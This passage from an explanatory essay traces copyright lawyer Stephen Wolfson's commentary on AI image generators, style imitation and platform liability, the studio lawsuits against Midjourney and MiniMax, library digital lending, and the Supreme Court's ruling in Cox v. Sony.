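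Wolfson's position is the safer guide to current law. The *Steinberg* poster copied the composition as well as the style, so the case doesn't show that copying style alone is infringement. Courts have considered several works together mainly in cases about fictional characters, such as James Bond, and connected series. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks*, a New York court refused to do this for a painter's style. But Sobel points out that no appeals court has confirmed such a refusal in a binding opinion, so the question remains open. Mengert's own reaction shows how hard such a case would be for a jury. She thought the model had picked up some of her colours and brush textures but "isn't actually mimicking my style".

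### Responsibility for what users make

In the last of the four posts for Creative Commons, published on 24 March, Wolfson considered the artists' claim that Stability AI and Midjourney should also be liable when a user infringes copyright. He wrote that if a distracted driver hits a cyclist, the driver is normally liable, not the maker of a car that worked properly. But under vicarious liability, a company is responsible for someone else's infringement if it can control the infringer and gets an "obvious and direct" financial benefit from the infringement.

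His argument about control relied on two cases brought by Perfect 10, a publisher of adult photographs. Google's image search had linked to websites that hosted Perfect 10's pictures without permission, and Visa had processed payments for such sites. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that neither company was vicariously liable because neither could directly control the websites, though each could have made infringement harder.

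Wolfson used *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* to discuss financial benefit. Giganews charged a subscription for access to Usenet, a network of discussion groups where users shared Perfect 10's pictures. The court required evidence that the infringing pictures attracted subscribers, and charging a flat fee wasn't enough.

Wolfson thought companies that make image generators should win on both points. They can ban a user, but he argued that they have no practical way to prevent infringement, because a user can recreate a protected work with generic words. Blocking phrases such as "in the style of" would also stop parodies and other lawful uses. As for money, Stability AI and Midjourney earned the same from users whatever the users made, didn't advertise infringement and discouraged it in their terms of service. The 93,000 uses of Rutkowski's name suggest that imitation attracts people, but by Wolfson's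 account imitating a style isn't usually infringement.

The argument about control is weaker. Google had no part in running the websites it linked to, whereas Midjourney's software makes the picture, so the company can check it before delivering it to the subscriber. Stability AI cannot do this when people run its open-source model on their own computers, but Wolfson treated the two companies alike.

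A filter that checks finished pictures, such as the *Star Wars* example in CC's 2026 brief, also avoids the problem of generic prompts. Such filters still make mistakes, and Wolfson was right that software can't reliably tell a parody from an infringing copy. But he asked whether a company could stop *all* infringing uses, which is a very strict test. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* explains that the Ninth Circuit asks whether a defendant has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct. A company with an imperfect filter could plausibly meet that test.

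### The film studios' lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Naraghi writes in *Major Studios Strike Back* that this was the first time major Hollywood studios had directly challenged a generative AI company. Warner Bros. filed its own suit, and the court consolidated the two cases that November, Law360 reported.

The studios have an easier case on similarity than Rutkowski would, because they are suing over characters rather than a style. Sobel explains that in the Ninth Circuit, copyright protects a character that has physical and conceptual qualities, is recognisable wherever it appears and is especially distinctive.

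The studios also avoid part of Wolfson's argument. He treated the user as the infringer and the toolmaker as a third party, but the studios say that Midjourney itself infringes by copying their characters in training and by distributing pictures and videos of them to subscribers (*Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026)). If they are right, they don't need to show that Midjourney controls its users. Wolfson's bicycle post helps them a little, because if somebody who types one word is mostly a spectator, it's harder to say that this person alone made the infringing picture.

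Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, takes a view closer to Wolfson's. He argues that nobody infringes "before you're done painting", because a user may change a generated picture before using it. This argument might protect a user who later removes Darth Vader, but Midjourney would still face the claim that it had already made and delivered a picture of him.

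The same three studios are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. One of the defendants, Nanonoble, moved to dismiss the copyright claims, relying partly on *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling on internet providers' liability for their customers (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026)). In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. The studios still have to prove their allegations, but he found that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026)). His opinion reproduced a picture of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO as an example (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*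 (2026)).

Filters are also an issue in the Midjourney case. The court refused most of Midjourney's requests for information about the studios' own use of AI but allowed limited evidence on technological safeguards, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*. In July 2026, Midjourney relied on *Cox* to ask the court to reject the claim of contributory infringement (encouraging or helping others to infringe). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

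That request was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Even if the court grants it, the claim that Midjourney itself infringes will remain. On 29 September the court approved a plan for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model.

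Film companies sometimes sue the user instead, which is closer to what Wolfson wanted. Alcon Entertainment sued Tesla and Elon Musk over a picture shown at a Tesla event that allegedly imitated *Blade Runner 2049*. Alcon had refused permission to use the film's imagery, and says Tesla and Musk then made the picture with an AI generator. The court let the case proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Suing the user is practical when the user is a large company that showed the picture at a public event, but a studio can hardly sue every Midjourney subscriber who generates an image of Darth Vader.

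## Advising the University of Pennsylvania on copyright and AI since 2023

Wolfson probably moved to the University of Pennsylvania between May 2023, when Creative Commons published the last of his posts, and the end of that October. According to Penn Libraries, he coordinates the university's support on copyright, fair use and information policy, and works with subject librarians to train and advise people on campus. He was still listed as Copyright Advisor on Penn's event pages in April 2025, and by that December he was also Assistant General Counsel.

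He also writes for the library's news site. Penn Libraries lists five articles under his name between October 2023 and April 2024, starting with a Halloween piece on horror, fantasy and the public domain. Four more on copyright, from October 2024 to July 2025, are almost certainly his, because NISO describes him as a regular writer for the site and three of the four cover subjects he gave workshops on within a few months.

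### Dances, samples and stand-up comedy

In *Is that TikTok dance meme copyrighted?* (Penn Libraries, November 2023), Wolfson asked whether anyone can own a dance that spreads online. US law has protected choreography since 1978, but the statute doesn't define the term. Alfonso Ribeiro, who played Carlton in *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, sued the maker of the video game *Fortnite* for including his character's dance. He dropped the case after the Copyright Office refused to register the dance because it thought the dance had too little creative expression.

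The choreographer Kyle Hanagami had more success suing over part of a longer routine. He lost in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit revived the case and defined choreography as movements and patterns "organized into a coherent whole". Wolfson compared this to ballet, where nobody owns the positions but copyright can protect how a choreographer combines them. Sobel makes much the same argument about artistic style. Wolfson didn't predict whether a short TikTok routine would count as choreography.

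In January 2024, Wolfson was much more worried about *Warhol v. Goldsmith* than he had been in the Creative Commons post of May 2023. He wrote in Penn Libraries' *How an Andy Warhol Photo Might Impact the Future of Music Sampling* (2024) that the Court's view of samples "imperils the future of music sampling". He was concerned about a passage that lists a musician who samples a song alongside a playwright who adapts a novel and a filmmaker who makes a sequel. Adaptations and sequels usually need the owner's permission, so the comparison suggests that samples do too.

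Wolfson thought the comparison between sampling and film adaptation was wrong. A film version redoes the original in another form, whereas a sampling artist builds something new from pieces of other recordings, much as a scholar uses quotations. He thought many if not most samples should be fair use. If artists always need a licence, newcomers may not be able to afford one, and any owner can refuse.

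His example was De La Soul's 1989 album *3 Feet High and Rising*, which didn't reach streaming services until 2023 because the group hadn't cleared the digital rights to many of its samples. Even then, the group had to change several songs. The example shows how much trouble licensing can cause, but all of that trouble came before *Warhol*, and the Court mentioned sampling only as an illustration in a case about a photograph.

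By April 2024 Wolfson had some evidence that the *Warhol* ruling might matter less than he feared. The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal inside the Copyright Office that hears claims of up to $30,000, had easily found fair use in a documentary's short clips of a 1986 performance by the comedian Andrew Dice Clay. The Board didn't cite *Warhol*, even though the documentary's producer had.

In Penn Libraries' *A 1980s comedy act, an Andy Warhol painting*, Wolfson suggested that *Warhol*'s reasoning might be hard to apply outside that case's unusual facts. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from the Copyright Claims Board, whose decisions, as he acknowledged, do not bind courts. He also told librarians that a library can opt out of all the Board's proceedings in advance, and that just over a thousand had done so, including Penn's.

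### Lending digital books

Wolfson's two articles on *Hachette v. Internet Archive* return to a problem from his UNT papers, which is that libraries can lend printed books under the first sale doctrine but have no equivalent right for digital copies. Controlled digital lending is an attempt to get around this. A library scans a printed book and lends the scan to one reader at a time, withholding the printed copy until the loan ends.

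In *Hachette Book Group v. Internet Archive*, published by Penn Libraries in February 2024, Wolfson traced controlled digital lending to a 2011 paper by Michelle Wu, a former director of Georgetown's law library. Kyle Courtney and David Hansen developed the legal argument in 2018. First sale covers distributing a copy but not making a new one, so they argued that fair use should cover the scan, since library lending is already lawful. They also thought that publishers lose nothing, because the library has paid for the book and never lends more copies at once than it owns. This assumes that a scan is worth no more to readers than the printed book. But people can borrow a scan without going to the library, which is also a large part of the appeal of the ebooks that publishers license.

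The Internet Archive, a non-profit online library, had lent scanned books for years without being sued. On 24 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it dropped the limit of one reader per copy, so thousands of people could borrow the same book at once. Publishers sued that June. The trial court rejected fair use for both the emergency programme and controlled digital lending in general.

In 2024 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the Internet Archive's lending of scans of 127 books also sold as ebooks wasn't fair use. The Archive lost on all four fair use factors. In Penn Libraries' *A look at the latest ruling against the Internet Archive*, Wolfson wrote that the decision "was not close". He thought a university might still be able to defend a smaller lending programme, or one for books with no ebook edition, but warned that other courts could apply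 the same reasoning to those programmes.

Wolfson objected mainly to the court's view that a change of medium, such as print to ebook, makes a derivative work. He argued that the statute gives owners separate rights over reproductions and derivative works, and that its examples of derivative works, such as translations and films, all add something to the original, while a page-by-page scan adds nothing. He would still have found the scans non-transformative, because they were reproductions that served the same purpose as the books. He worried that a broad definition of derivative works would leave less room for fair use in later cases.

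Wolfson welcomed the Second Circuit's ruling that the lending was not commercial. The trial court had called it commercial because it attracted members and donations. The Second Circuit reasoned that, by that standard, almost everything a non-profit does would be commercial.

### Articles and workshops on AI

In June 2025 Wolfson wrote about two AI rulings for Penn Libraries. He thought the appeals court's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a machine can't be an author, was "exactly right". Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and a machine needs no encouragement. The statute also assumes human authors, for instance by requiring a signature to transfer a copyright.

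He was much less happy with the trial court's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the Westlaw case. The Third Circuit upheld that decision in September 2026. Westlaw's editors often take headnotes word for word from court opinions, which aren't under copyright. The judge held that choosing the words to quote was creative enough for copyright, and Wolfson disagreed. Copyright can protect a selection, as it did in *Zarya of the Dawn*, so the dispute is over whether picking out a single passage takes enough creativity.

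On fair use, Wolfson thought Ross's training was like the scanning for Google Books. The judge accepted that Ross's customers couldn't see the headnotes, so Wolfson asked how the tool could be a substitute for them. The tool competed with Westlaw as a whole, but Thomson Reuters was suing over the headnotes. The weakness of this argument is that the headnotes and Ross's tool both helped lawyers find relevant cases.

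Three weeks later, in Penn Libraries' *A Look at the U.S. Copyright Office's Report on AI and Copyright*, Wolfson questioned the Office's draft report on training. The Office thought that whether training is transformative depends partly on how people later use the model, but Wolfson considered training and later use separate activities. He gave the example of researchers who train a model on popular music and release it publicly, after which somebody else uses it to make infringing songs. He asked whether the training would still be transformative, and whether the researchers or the user would be liable. He also thought the Office had misread *Warhol*, which he took to require a narrow comparison between the original and one particular use.

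His 2023 argument relied on the same separation between training and output. It is most convincing when the developer and the user are different people with different aims, as in his example, and less so when a company trains a model to sell the output.

In July, after the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, Wolfson wrote *Does AI ‘Dilute’ the Market for Books Written by Human Authors?* for Penn Libraries. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria had answered that no child could produce countless competing books. Wolfson called the focus on market dilution "troubling". Courts often ask whether a use replaces the original, not whether it competes in the same general market, and he feared that asking the broader question would damage fair use well beyond AI.

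But he conceded more to authors than he had in 2023, when he thought competition from AI pictures might be the wrong comparison. He now accepted that protecting authors from potentially unfair competition fits the purpose of copyright, and objected mainly to the effect on other uses. He asked what the solution was and answered, "I'm not sure". As in 2023, he hoped developers and creators could agree on standards, with the law preventing the worst abuses.

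His workshops for Penn Libraries covered similar topics. In *Copyright Chat* (2024), he discussed when work made with AI has an author. Two months later, in *Copyright's Creativity Requirement* (2024), he discussed whether a prompt can be creative enough to make the result copyrightable. In 2025, he gave public sessions on the Westlaw case and the Copyright Office's reports. He also gave a talk at Penn's dental library. He illustrated several of the event listings with AI-generated pictures, as he had done for Creative Commons.

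At a workshop on 14 April 2026, Wolfson spoke about the US lawsuits over AI. There were more than 50 by then, up from just over 30 in his article of the previous June. Penn AI's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Creative Works* (2026) lists the workshop's topics but does not include his views on any of the cases. The July 2025 article is therefore his latest known statement on the training lawsuits.

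### The interview on Cox v. Sony

In December 2025 Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to be widely available, interviewed Wolfson about a different kind of copyright case in *Universities as Internet Service Providers (ISPs), an Interview with Stephen Wolfson*. He spoke for himself, not for Penn.

Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, in 2018, alleging that it kept serving customers they had repeatedly reported for downloading music illegally. A jury awarded them $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. Wolfson had made a similar argument for AI companies in 2023. But the court upheld liability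 for contributory infringement because Cox had continued to provide access to people it knew would infringe. The Supreme Court heard Cox's appeal on this point in the month of the interview.

A university also provides internet access to thousands of people. Wolfson thought disconnecting a student or professor would have much the same effect as suspending or dismissing them. Innocent people who shared the connection could lose access too. He could also easily imagine someone using a dubious copyright claim to disrupt research or a course they disliked.

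Wolfson doubted that copyright owners could reliably identify one person on a campus network. Several groups that filed briefs in the case had cited studies showing that infringement notices are often wrong. Even when a notice names the right person, the use may be lawful, and finding out can take a thorough investigation. He therefore wanted universities to review accusations before disconnecting anyone, though he admitted that a system for this might be hard to build.

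Authors Alliance asked whether section 512(e) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act would protect universities. The Act's "safe harbors" shield internet providers from some copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, and 512(e) is a special provision for universities. Wolfson said he had never dealt with it in practice, but found it very limited. It covers only faculty and graduate students whom the university employs, not undergraduates or members of the public who use the library. Universities can also use the general safe harbors, but those require a policy for terminating repeat infringers' accounts, so universities would still face pressure to disconnect people.

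Some universities might hire outside companies to run their networks and take on the risk. Wolfson worried that these companies would restrict students and researchers even more, because the companies may not share a university's commitment to academic freedom.

Finally, Wolfson worried about the effects of *Cox* beyond campuses. Under *Sony v. Universal* (the Betamax case) and *MGM v. Grokster* (a 2005 case about file-sharing software), a company could distribute technology with substantial lawful uses as long as it didn't encourage infringement. If *Cox* made companies responsible for customers who seemed likely to infringe, he thought cautious developers might hold back useful products or block lawful uses, though he said he didn't know whether this would happen.

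### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is "tailored to" it. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts.

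This removes most of the legal pressure Wolfson feared. Analog's *Observations on Cox v. Sony* (2026), a blog post by a copyright teacher, points out that under the Fourth Circuit's rule, a provider might have had to cut off an entire library because of one reader.

The ruling makes an inaccurate infringement notice less dangerous, because a provider doesn't become liable just by ignoring it, but it doesn't make notices more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the music companies had told Cox which connections were involved but not who had used them. Wolfson's doubt about identifying people on a campus network is similar. The ruling doesn't give students a right to a hearing. A university that still wants the general safe harbors needs a termination policy and has to decide how much proof to require before applying it.

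Universities now need section 512(e) less, though it is as narrow as before. The Court held that the safe harbors are only defenses, so failing to qualify for one doesn't by itself make a provider liable. Sotomayor objected that providers now have little reason to meet the conditions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make some of those conditions mandatory, which would revive Wolfson's concerns about disconnecting people.

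In *Cox*, the Court kept the rules from *Sony* and *Grokster*, as Wolfson had hoped, and rejected any other basis for contributory liability. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users create. Wolfson had reached a similar conclusion in March 2023, but he was writing about vicarious liability, which the Court didn't consider. The ruling also doesn't protect a company that infringes copyright itself.
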